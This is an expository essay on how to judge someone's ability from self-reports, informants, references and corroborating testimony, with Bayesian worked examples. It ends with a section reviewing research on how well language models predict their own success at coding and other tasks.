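Supervisors do less well. Bommer and colleagues found in 1995 that supervisors' ratings correlated at 0.39 with countable results, such as sales or units produced, after correction for measurement error. Some of the mismatch may not be the supervisors' fault. A salesman with a rich territory can sell more than a better salesman with a poor one, and a fair supervisor will allow for this. Countable results also omit useful work, such as helping a new analyst.

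Supervisors and peers agree with each other more than either agrees with the worker. In a 1988 meta-analysis, Harris and Schaubroeck found a corrected correlation of 0.62 between supervisor and peer ratings, compared with about 0.35 between either of them and the worker's own rating. The simplest explanation is that workers are the worse judges, but supervisors and peers may also agree partly because they talk to each other and have heard the same stories about who is good.

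Supervisors also mostly see typical rather than maximum performance. A supervisor may accurately rate a capable but bored analyst's work as mediocre and still be wrong about what she could do.

### When a person cannot notice the decline

Someone with dementia may be unaware that his memory has worsened. He may miss an appointment and not remember that he had one, so he may sincerely tell a doctor that he has no problem. A relative who lives with him may have heard him ask the same question four times. Unlike the job applicant, he gains nothing by overstating his ability, and promising him privacy or warning him that his answer will be checked would not make it more accurate.

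Doctors can use a questionnaire to gather what the relative knows. One of the best known is the Informant Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly, or IQCODE, which Anthony Jorm and colleagues developed in Australia in the late 1980s. The full version has 26 questions about everyday tasks, such as recalling a recent conversation, learning to use a new gadget or handling money. For each task, the informant compares the person's ability now with ten years earlier and rates the change from 1 (much improved) to 5 (much worse), where 3 means little change. The score is the average of the ratings.

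An informant can answer these questions because they are about visible behaviour and change. A doctor who meets the patient for the first time cannot see change. Asking about it helps with people who have had little schooling, who may do badly on a memory and reasoning test without having declined at all. The test can also miss real decline, since a retired professor may lose a great deal and still pass.

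Researchers judge the questionnaire against clinical diagnosis. In a 2014 Cochrane review of studies of people living in the community, Quinn and colleagues found that a cutoff of about 3.3 identified 80 per cent of people with dementia and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of those without it. About 14 per cent of the people in these studies had dementia. Among 1,000 such people, the questionnaire would flag 112 of the 140 with dementia and 138 of the 860 without it, so fewer than half of those flagged would have dementia. The questionnaire is therefore a reasonable way to decide whom to examine further, but it cannot diagnose dementia.

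The same cutoff works differently in hospitals and memory clinics. Harrison and colleagues' 2015 review of those settings found that it caught 91 per cent of people with dementia but also flagged 34 per cent of those without it, so the likelihood ratio falls to 2.7. Patients without dementia in these settings often have another illness that affects their memory, so their relatives have noticed a real decline.

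Both reviews may overstate the accuracy somewhat. Clinicians usually interview a relative before they diagnose dementia, so the diagnosis and the questionnaire can depend on the same person's account. An informant can also misjudge the decline. Jorm concluded in his own 2004 review that the informant's anxiety or depression, and the quality of their relationship with the patient, affect the score.

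### Answering on someone else's behalf

Survey researchers often rely on a proxy, someone who answers questions about another person. In some surveys this just saves money. The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks how well each member of a household speaks English, and usually one member answers for everyone. The official figures on English ability are therefore based partly on people's opinions of how well their relatives speak it.

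In other surveys, a proxy is necessary because the person is too ill to answer. If researchers studying older people left out everyone who could not manage an interview, they would miss many people with dementia and underestimate how common it is. In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, a relative can respond instead and answers a short version of the IQCODE.

Proxies are most reliable about things they can see. They tend to agree with the person about whether he can climb stairs or dress himself, but less about pain or low mood, as Vazire's model would predict. They also tend to report more difficulty than the person does, and the researcher often cannot tell who is wrong. The person may be hiding his difficulties or be unaware of them, but a carer who finds the work hard may exaggerate how much help he needs. A direct test, such as timing him as he stands up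 and walks a few metres, can settle some of these disagreements.

People whose proxies answered for them will usually look more impaired than people who answered for themselves, but mostly because people who need a proxy are sicker. To measure the effect of using a proxy, researchers have to question both the person and the proxy about the same abilities.

### How informants go wrong

Even a well-placed observer may rate someone too generously, which psychologists call leniency. This does little harm when one informant is equally generous to everyone he rates, because the ranking stays the same. Luan and colleagues point out that informants' ratings are more uniformly positive than self-ratings, so they distort the ranking less. But applicants usually have different referees. If a generous referee gives one analyst 9 out of 10 and a strict referee gives another 7, the difference may reflect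 only how strict the referees are.

Informants also let an overall impression affect their judgment of separate qualities, an error known as the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely related to be separate judgments. Something similar may explain the surprising correlation of 0.35 that Connelly and Ones found between students' grades and observers' ratings of their extraversion. The correlation was highest when a head teacher, referee or interviewer gave the ratings, and much lower or even negative when friends or classmates did. Connelly and Ones suspect that the adults mistook ambition for sociability in students who were eager to impress them. A colleague who finds the applicant charming may likewise overrate her skill in statistics.

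The letter of recommendation effect makes favourable reports less informative even when every referee is honest. An applicant can name two colleagues who admired her work even if seven out of ten thought it poor. Researchers face a milder version of this problem when they let volunteers nominate informants. Zola and colleagues found that people who sought or provided reports were more open and agreeable than the rest of their sample.

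Finally, informants can have something to gain or lose themselves. A manager may praise a weak analyst to be rid of her, or give a good one a lukewarm reference to keep her. A relative who lives with a claimant also benefits from his disability payments. Jawahar and Williams reported in 1997 that supervisors' ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher when they affected pay or promotion than when they were used for research or staff development. That is not much smaller than the 0.45 standard deviations by which Birkeland and colleagues found applicants inflate their own conscientiousness. Supervisors also feel the pressure of high stakes, because they have to face their employees after the employees read their ratings.

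### References and letters of recommendation

References combine most of these faults. A referee has little to gain from criticising the applicant and may fear a lawsuit. Some former employers will confirm only her job title and dates of employment, which helps check her record but not her skill. As these faults would suggest, references predict performance only modestly. Hunter and Hunter's 1984 review put their correlation with supervisors' ratings at 0.26 after correction, close to the average for self-ratings of ability.

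Letters can also reflect the writer more than the applicant. In 1981, Baxter and colleagues found that two letters by the same writer about different people resembled each other more than two letters by different writers about the same person. If one professor calls every student "hard-working" and another calls every student "creative", those words don't help an admissions committee tell the students apart.

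Letters still have some value. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones concluded in 2014 that they correlate positively but weakly with several kinds of success at university. They also found that letters add something to grades and test scores in predicting who finishes a degree, which depends heavily on motivation. A supervisor can observe how a student recovers from a failed experiment, which exams don't measure.

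An employer can improve on the usual letter by changing who he asks and what he asks them. Confidentiality also matters, because Ceci and Peters found in 1984 that referees wrote more favourably when the applicant could read the letter. The employer can also ask a referee who else worked closely with the applicant and, with the applicant's permission, phone that person. The applicant then has less control over who is consulted, and a second informant helps to average out one person's quirks.

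Questions to a referee should be about what he saw. A general question such as "Is she a good analyst?" invites leniency and halo effects, whereas "Which forecasts did you see her produce, and who else worked on them?" may reveal that he knows only the finished product. In 2004, Taylor and colleagues tested a structured telephone check in which every referee answered the same questions about specific behaviour at work. The answers helped to predict how supervisors later rated the people who were hired. Asking for a comparison can also help, because a referee who calls everyone excellent must think harder when asked how many of the last ten analysts he worked with were better.

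Training also improves ratings, particularly when raters practise on examples of good and poor work until they apply the same standard. This is practical for a company's own supervisors but not for a stranger who has agreed to a ten-minute call. For an outside applicant, the best informant report may be one that already exists, such as an annual review. Her manager may have been lenient, but if he wrote the review before she thought of leaving, he wasn't trying to help her get this job.

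## How much should agreement between two reports raise confidence?

An employer who has read the applicant's claim to be an expert, and has heard her former colleague agree, still has to decide how far to believe it. The standard way to combine the two reports is Bayes' rule. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30 per cent means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

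### From a claim to a probability

In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 applicants are expert analysts and 700 are not. Because a job is at stake, 95 per cent of the experts and 70 per cent of the others claim to be experts. That makes 285 true claims and 490 false ones, so a claim raises the probability that an applicant is an expert from 30 per cent to only 37 per cent. If nothing depended on the answer, perhaps 80 per cent of the experts and 30 per cent of the others would make the claim, and it would raise the probability to 53 per cent.

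Not claiming to be an expert is more informative when the stakes are high. Only 5 per cent of able applicants fail to make the claim, compared with 30 per cent of the others. An applicant who doesn't make it has a 7 per cent chance of being able.

Suppose the colleague has formed his own opinion and would endorse 85 per cent of able analysts and 30 per cent of the others. His endorsement raises the probability from 37 to 62 per cent. The table compares his endorsement with other evidence. Each of the last three rows starts from the high-stakes claim.

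| Evidence | Share of able applicants with this evidence | Share of others | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 30% |
| Claim at low stakes | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 53% |
| Claim at high stakes | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 37% |
| Then an independent colleague endorses her | 85% | 30% | 2.8 | 62% |
| Or a colleague who repeats her claim half the time endorses her | 92.5% | 65% | 1.4 | 45% |
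| Or she passes a work sample | 90% | 10% | 9 | 84% |

People often misjudge how much agreement between reports should raise their confidence. In *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch asked 60 Americans to imagine running a business where petty cash had gone missing. One witness, Chris, reports 95 per cent of real thefts but also reports a theft 10 per cent of the time when there was none. The other witnesses raise false alarms equally often but report only 15 per cent of real thefts, so their reports are weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a theft was 50 per cent likely to begin with, Chris's report raises the probability to 90 per cent, and a weaker witness who agrees should still raise it to 93.

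Only 47 per cent of participants said that the weaker witness made a theft more likely. Fewer than a third answered correctly every time a witness agreed with an earlier one. Phillips and colleagues suggest that some people may average the reports, so that adding a weak report to a strong one lowers their confidence. An employer who did this could rate an applicant lower for having a second, weaker supporter.

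### When a second report is only an echo

The employer can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the two reports are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the applicant is able, learning that she made the claim does not change the chance that her colleague endorses her. If A stands for "she is able", E₁ for her claim and E₂ for his endorsement, the condition is

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

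The two reports can still be related if the applicant and the person endorsing her both know something about her work. Applicants who claim expertise will then get more endorsements than those who don't, because both reports depend on ability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, point out that two testimonies can be independent in the ordinary sense and still be no more trustworthy than one. Conditional independence is enough to make two supporting witnesses better than one, but it is stricter than necessary, so a second report can still add something when the condition does not quite hold.

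The colleague in the table who repeats the applicant's claim half the time does not meet the condition. Among able applicants who claim expertise, he endorses half automatically and 85 per cent of the rest, or 92.5 per cent in total. Among less able applicants who make the same claim, he endorses half automatically and 30 per cent of the rest, or 65 per cent in total. His endorsement therefore raises the probability that the applicant is able only to 45 per cent. If he always repeated her claim, his likelihood ratio would be 1 and the employer would learn nothing from him.

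A colleague who hasn't spoken to the applicant can still agree with her without adding independent evidence. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder case in which one source says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but it deserves little belief if the sources agreed on it beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. Similarly, a colleague who assumes that the applicant writes good code because her title was "senior analyst" adds no evidence if the employer has already read that title.

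Witnesses may not realise that they share a source. In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing* describes how five witnesses wrongly identified a man named Bloodsworth. Several had seen him in handcuffs on the evening news before picking him out of a line-up. The article also cites a 2011 review of the trial transcripts of 190 people who had been wrongly convicted, which found that several eyewitnesses had identified the defendant in 36 per cent of the cases. The review shows that several people can make the same mistake, but not how often agreeing witnesses are mistaken, because it covered only wrongful convictions.

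Two reports can each support a claim separately but fail to strengthen it together, a problem examined in *The corroboration paradox* (Wagner, 2013). Suppose two referees each write that the applicant has "a rare gift for turning numbers into decisions". Either letter alone would count in her favour, but the identical wording suggests that she drafted both.

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, objects that conditional independence is too easy to satisfy. He argues that even a trivial variation on an experiment would count as independent of the original, so a scientist could keep adding support for a hypothesis by repeating nearly the same experiment. Similarly, an employer who gave an applicant the same sales file twice, and multiplied the odds by 9 after each pass, would raise the probability that the applicant has the skill from 37 to 98 per cent.

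But the employer should not multiply here, because the two results are not conditionally independent. If a weak analyst passes because the file happens to suit the one method she knows, she will pass again for the same reason. Hudson himself traces the problem to common causes of this kind, so his objection is a good reason to check for conditional independence, but not to reject every argument from agreement.

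The employer can ask what could make both reports wrong at once. Claveau describes evidence as more varied the fewer potential reasons for unreliability its sources share, so independence is a matter of degree. Gardiner (2023) argues in *Corroboration* that corroborating evidence not only raises the probability of a claim but also rules out remaining ways it could be wrong. For example, if the employer suspects that the applicant took credit for a senior analyst's work, he should ask the senior analyst, because another friend who saw only the finished forecasts would not know whose work they were.

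### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that agreement among "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" can make the story very probable, because independent liars are unlikely to invent the same lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Lewis thought that each witness still needed a little credibility alone. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement between independent witnesses would support their story even if none of them had any.

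Lewis is right if the witnesses are conditionally independent. A witness with no credibility is equally likely to make his report whether it is true or false, so his likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the ratios of any number of such witnesses still gives 1. If ten referees each toss a coin to decide whether to endorse an applicant, unanimous praise is unlikely, but it is as likely for a bad applicant as for a good one. But if ten independent referees each have even slight credibility, with a ratio of 1.2, their combined ratio is 6.2.

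Michael Huemer published a version of this argument against BonJour in 1997 but later came to doubt it. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he explains that the argument needs the assumption of conditional independence. Without it, two reports that are uninformative on their own can be informative when they agree. Suppose two referees each endorse half of the able applicants and half of the others, but always give the same answer about able applicants and opposite answers about the others. One endorsement alone is uninformative, but an applicant endorsed by both must be able. This is mathematically possible, but it is hard to see how two real colleagues would come to behave this way.

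Other philosophers question whether probability is the right framework for the dispute. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, examines it with a model based on how well claims explain one another. Lewis's answer is safer for an employer who wants to know how likely it is that an applicant can do the job. The employer should establish that each referee knows something about the applicant before counting how many agree.

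### Agreement on an unlikely answer

Philosophers also disagree about whether agreement is more convincing when the claim was unlikely beforehand. Much of this debate concerns Cohen's *How Can One Testimony Corroborate Another?* (1976). Erik Olsson read Cohen as saying that the less probable a claim is at first, the more probable it becomes when two witnesses agree on it. Bovens, Hartmann and two colleagues defended Cohen, and Olsson replied that they had improved his model but that their defence failed.

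How much agreement should raise confidence depends on how false reports arise. In the job example, a fixed share of weak analysts get a false endorsement, so a lower starting probability means a lower final one. If only 10 per cent of applicants were able instead of 30, an applicant with both the claim and the independent endorsement would have a 30 per cent chance of being able, instead of 62.

Agreement raises confidence more when people who don't know the answer have many wrong answers to choose from. Suppose the employer asks which statistical method the applicant used on her last project. Each informant knows the answer half the time and otherwise guesses at random, and every method is equally likely at the start.

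| Possible methods | Chance of a given method at the start | After one informant names it | After two independent informants name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 20 | 5% | 52.5% | 96% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 99% |

With 100 methods to choose from, one informant's answer is barely more likely to be right than wrong, but two people who guess will almost never choose the same wrong method. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, likewise finds that a witness loses no credibility by reporting something improbable only because it is specific, such as the result of a fair lottery. When an unlikely report does make a witness less credible, agreement from an independent witness can restore some of that credibility.

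The employer should therefore ask the applicant and her colleague open questions. If both say that last year's forecast went wrong because one warehouse reported its sales in boxes instead of units, they are unlikely to have given the same explanation by chance. They could still have rehearsed it, so the employer should ask about a detail that neither would expect.

Reports that fit together better are not always more likely to be true. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, compares two witnesses who give the same detailed description of a robber, down to his green shoes, with two who agree only that he wore a blue leather jacket. Both pairs agree completely, but the first pair's agreement is more striking. Philosophers have proposed several measures of such coherence, but Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that none of these measures guarantees that the more coherent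 set is more probable, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. Which of two stories is more probable can depend on how reliable the sources are, so the employer still has to consider the references' reliability, however well they match.

### How much another informant adds

Informants often give ratings instead of a yes or a no, and an employer can average them. Suppose each of k informants gives ratings that correlate r with actual performance and ρ with every other informant's ratings. The correlation between their average rating and performance is

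R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The derivation starts by scaling every rating and the measure of performance to a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the k ratings then has a covariance of kr with performance and a variance of k + k(k − 1)ρ. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives R. As k grows, R approaches a ceiling of r/√ρ.

The table uses an r of 0.30. Its middle column uses an assumed correlation of 0.40 between informants' ratings, which is within the range that Connelly and Ones found when two observers rated the same person's personality.

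| Number of informants | R if ratings correlate at 0.40 | R if ratings correlate at 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Ceiling | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The last column shows how strongly the informants' ratings would correlate if they were related only because each partly reflects the same performance. The correlation would then be 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09. This is the equivalent of conditional independence for ratings. The informants' errors are unrelated, so they cancel out in a large enough group. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Olsson also discusses, relies on a similar assumption. If voters are independent and each is somewhat reliable, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as more people vote.

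When informants' ratings correlate at 0.40, most of that correlation comes from shared errors, which averaging cannot remove. The informants may all have heard the same office gossip. If an employer hires the quarter of analyst applicants with the highest average ratings, about 38 of every 100 hires will be top-quarter performers with one informant per applicant, 42 with three and 45 with ten.

Someone who already has a colleague's ratings of a client would do better to add a different kind of informant than a second colleague. Suppose the client's self-ratings correlate at 0.25 with performance and at 0.10 with the colleague's ratings. Averaging the client's and the colleague's ratings gives a correlation with performance of 0.37. Adding a second colleague instead gives 0.36, even though that colleague is a better judge than the client.

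### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Two sets of ratings may correlate because both are accurate or because both share the same error. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed telling these apart by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The traits can be skills, with each kind of rater counting as a method. In an invented example, a large group of analysts rate their own skill at coding and at explaining results, and a colleague rates each analyst on both.

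| | Self: coding | Self: explaining | Colleague: coding | Colleague: explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self: coding | (0.85) | | | |
| Self: explaining | 0.55 | (0.80) | | |
| Colleague: coding | 0.35 | 0.18 | (0.85) | |
| Colleague: explaining | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each rating is with itself. The correlations of 0.35 and 0.30 are between different raters judging the same skill. Campbell and Fiske called this kind of agreement convergent validity. These correlations should be clearly above zero. They should also be higher than the correlations between different raters judging different skills, and they are, since those are 0.18 and 0.20.

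The correlations between analysts' and colleagues' ratings of the same skill should also exceed the correlations between one rater's judgments of the two skills, which are 0.55 and 0.60, but they fall well short. In this example, a rating depends more on who gives it than on which skill it describes, probably because of the halo effect. The ratings therefore have little discriminant validity, meaning they do not separate the two skills well. The employer should also discount the correlation of 0.35 for coding, because analysts' and colleagues' ratings correlate at about 0.2 even when they describe different skills. That may be because good coders really do explain their results better, but the raters may also share a general impression of who is good.

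The matrix is vulnerable to copied reports. If the colleague only repeats what each analyst has told him about each skill, he raises the correlations that count as evidence of convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted the methods to be as different as possible. An employer could add a coding exercise and a recorded presentation, which do not depend on anyone's account of the skill.

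### What to make of disagreement

The employer learns more if the independent colleague declines to endorse the applicant than if he endorses her. The colleague declines for 15 per cent of able analysts and 70 per cent of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 0.21 and the probability that she is able falls from 37 to 11 per cent. The colleague who repeats her claim half the time declines less often, but when he does, the probability also falls to 11 per cent, because he can disagree with her only when he has used his own judgment. A colleague's loyalty to the applicant can therefore weaken his endorsement as evidence without weakening his refusal.

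Declining to endorse someone is different from declining to comment. If someone's former company confirms only job titles and dates for everyone, its silence about their abilities has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should neither raise nor lower confidence in what they claim.

The two sources may also disagree. If the colleague declines to endorse her but she passes the work sample, the probability that she is able is 53 per cent. If he endorses her but she fails, it is 15 per cent. These figures assume that both sources are about the same ability, which the employer should check before relying on them. The colleague may be describing her typical performance, while the work sample shows her maximum performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incoherence is often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs, and here those beliefs include the assumed error rates. For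 example, if the colleague turns out never to have seen her code, the employer should no longer assume that he can recognise 85 per cent of able analysts.

### When a direct test is worth its cost

A work sample is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a company gains $10,000 by hiring an able analyst, loses $20,000 by hiring a weak one, and neither gains nor loses by hiring nobody. It should then hire an applicant only if the probability that she is able is above two thirds. Given her claim and the independent endorsement, that probability is 62 per cent, so hiring her would lose the company about $1,300 on average. If the company gives her the work sample and hires her only if she passes, it gains about $4,800 on average before paying for the test, so the test is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

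If a bad hire cost only $1,000, the same test would be a waste of money. A candidate who failed it would still have a 15 per cent chance of being able, and hiring her would bring an average gain of about $700. The test would also be useless if earlier evidence had already raised the probability that she was able to 95 per cent, because a failure would lower it only to 68 per cent and the employer would still hire her at the original costs.

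A direct test is therefore most useful when a mistake would be serious and the reports leave the employer close to changing his mind. It is more likely to be useful when the applicant has a lot at stake, because her own claim is then weaker evidence but a supervised test is no easier to pass. The calculation assumes that the person is trying to pass, and someone claiming a disability benefit may not be.

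## How well do language models know what they can do?

Someone with an untidy file of sales records might ask a language model whether it can forecast next quarter's sales from them. The model generates its answer like any other text, by computing which words are likely to come next, without having to try the task first. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) points out that a model cannot run itself to see what it would do, so any statement about its own behaviour has to be an estimate. The estimate may sound convincing even if it is false. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) notes that models learn from a large share of everything people have written, including many descriptions people give of themselves.

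The answer can still be informative, since a model may have learned from the same writing which kinds of problem are hard. Researchers therefore compare a model's self-reports with a criterion, as they do with people. This is much easier with models, because a program can score thousands of attempts.

### Before the task and after the answer

A model can state its chance of success before it attempts a task, which researchers call advance confidence, or after it has produced an answer, which they call after-the-fact confidence. Someone deciding whether to give a model the sales file needs advance confidence. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2022. They had models judge whether a given answer was true, and separately trained models to predict whether they knew the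 answer to a question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) notes that most later research has studied after-the-fact confidence.

Two measures describe how good such predictions are. One is overconfidence, the gap between predicted and actual success. The other is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen task the model solved received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the predictions separate solved tasks from failed ones perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. In this invented example, a model makes predictions about five tasks.

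| Task | Predicted chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two files | 90% | Solved |
| Remove duplicate records | 85% | Failed |
| Draw a chart | 80% | Solved |
| Fit a regression | 70% | Solved |
| Forecast sales | 60% | Failed |

The average prediction is 77 per cent and the model solves 60 per cent of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 17 points. The three solved tasks and two failed ones can be paired in six ways. The solved task has the higher prediction in four of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Subtracting 17 points from every prediction would remove the overconfidence without changing the AUROC, much as adding two points to every applicant's self-rating didn't change the ratings' correlation with performance.

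### Predicting success on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut began with 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve it, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. Separately, they had the model write the program and ran tests on it. The models came from Meta's Llama family, OpenAI's GPT family up to GPT 5.1, and Anthropic's Claude family up to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Some of the tested models can generate hidden reasoning before they reply, and the researchers switched this off so that a model couldn't solve the task before predicting its success.

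Every model tested was overconfident. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their predictions were somewhat useful for choosing between tasks. Newer and larger models did not generally predict better, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise as general ability increased. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. The researchers did not give people the same tasks, but they cite a study of trivia questions in which models distinguished what they knew from what they didn't about as well as people did, or better.

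*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three newer models on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, such as repairing a program or setting up a server. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest models whose weights are public. Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of it with further training for this kind of work. Each average prediction in the table is the success rate plus the overconfidence the paper reports.

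| Model | Easier tasks: predicted | Easier tasks: solved | Harder tasks: predicted | Harder tasks: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough. The predictions are also a poor guide to which model is better. Qwen3.5-9B gave higher predictions than Tmax-9B on both sets of tasks but solved fewer of them. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

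The researchers also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40 on the easier tasks, so a user would have done better to ignore their predictions and assume even odds. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21. It would have scored 0.20 if it had predicted its true success rate of 73 per cent for every task, although nobody would know that rate without testing the model first.

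Judging finished work was also difficult. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each of the easier tasks 32 times and then scored its own attempts. The attempt it rated highest was correct on 54 per cent of tasks, compared with 42 per cent for an attempt picked at random. A perfect judge would have reached 85 per cent, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt.

### Accepting or declining paid work

Barkan and colleagues also had the models make decisions, since predictions matter most when someone acts on them. Each model played a software contractor who received nine contract offers, one at a time. A correct program earned one dollar, and an incorrect one lost one dollar. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. The full history stayed in the model's input, so the model could in principle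 learn from its failures.

The researchers took 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. From these they built 512 sequences of nine tasks, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, with small substitutions for two models released later. Half of the contracts were therefore within a model's ability. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. Tasks that every model solves or every model fails are probably easier to tell apart than ordinary ones, so the setting was fairly generous.

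The models responded differently to failure. GPT 4.1 hardly lowered its predictions or the share of contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also improved substantially, but Opus 4, a larger Claude model, did worse than all the Sonnets. Every model was still overconfident at the end, predicting success more than half the time even though it had been unable to do half the earlier tasks.

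Sonnet 3.5 earned more without becoming better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose, for example, that a model accepts 99 per cent of the contracts it can complete and 94 per cent of those it cannot, and earns an average of 2.5 cents per contract. If it requires more confidence before accepting, and so takes 65 per cent of the contracts it can complete and 35 per cent of those it cannot, it earns 15 cents. Its predictions may rank the tasks exactly as before. They were already informative, but the model made little use of them when it accepted nearly every contract.

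The researchers also examined whether the decisions made sense given the stated probabilities. A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept whenever the chance of success, p, is above 50 per cent, because the expected profit is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars. The models did mostly accept contracts above some threshold and decline those below it. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

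p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the profit so far and u is the value that the model's choices imply for each level of profit. If a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 70 per cent, and we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Its choices treat losing a dollar as 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. Barkan and colleagues found such risk aversion in all the models. It partly compensated for their overconfidence, since a model that demands a stated 70 per cent will turn down some contracts that it wrongly rates at 60.

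The models therefore lost money mainly because they overestimated their chances of success, not because they ignored their own estimates. A user could partly correct for this by recording a model's past predictions and results and setting a stricter threshold.

### Confidence in the middle of a long task

Barkan and colleagues expected models to get better at predicting their success as they worked on a task, as people usually do. They gave five OpenAI models and five Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects. Each model could run up to 70 commands per task, and after each command it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug.

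All the models were overconfident here as well, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. After submitting their work, four of the ten models (GPT 4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 with its reasoning switched off) separated successes from failures significantly better than after the first command. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed, until their confidence in the two groups was more similar. Models that generated hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

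The tests used to judge whether a program works can be wrong. If some correct repairs fail the tests, a model will look more overconfident than it is. This would not explain why the Sonnet models' confidence kept rising on the tasks they failed, unless faulty tests accounted for most of those failures.

An AUROC can also look good because a model recognises hard tasks, even if it cannot tell when a particular attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures these abilities separately, using small models that do chores in a simulated household. Before any special training, the confidence they stated in their first few steps separated tasks with an AUROC of about 0.83, but the figure was only 0.46 to 0.61 among attempts at the same task. Over whole attempts it was about 0.65, lower than the 0.68 to 0.75 an observer could achieve by counting the steps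 taken. A supervisor deciding when to stop a failing attempt may therefore learn more from how long it has gone on than from asking the model.

### Small changes to the task or the question

If a model judges its abilities consistently, translating a task into Spanish should not change whether it says it can do it. *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are now old. Each model wrote 136 problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it classed as feasible for itself, both at first and when asked again. The researchers then made three variants of each problem by swapping technical terms, translating the instructions and changing the numbers by about 15 per cent. The models classed many of the variants as infeasible, from 46 per cent for Claude to 79 per cent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

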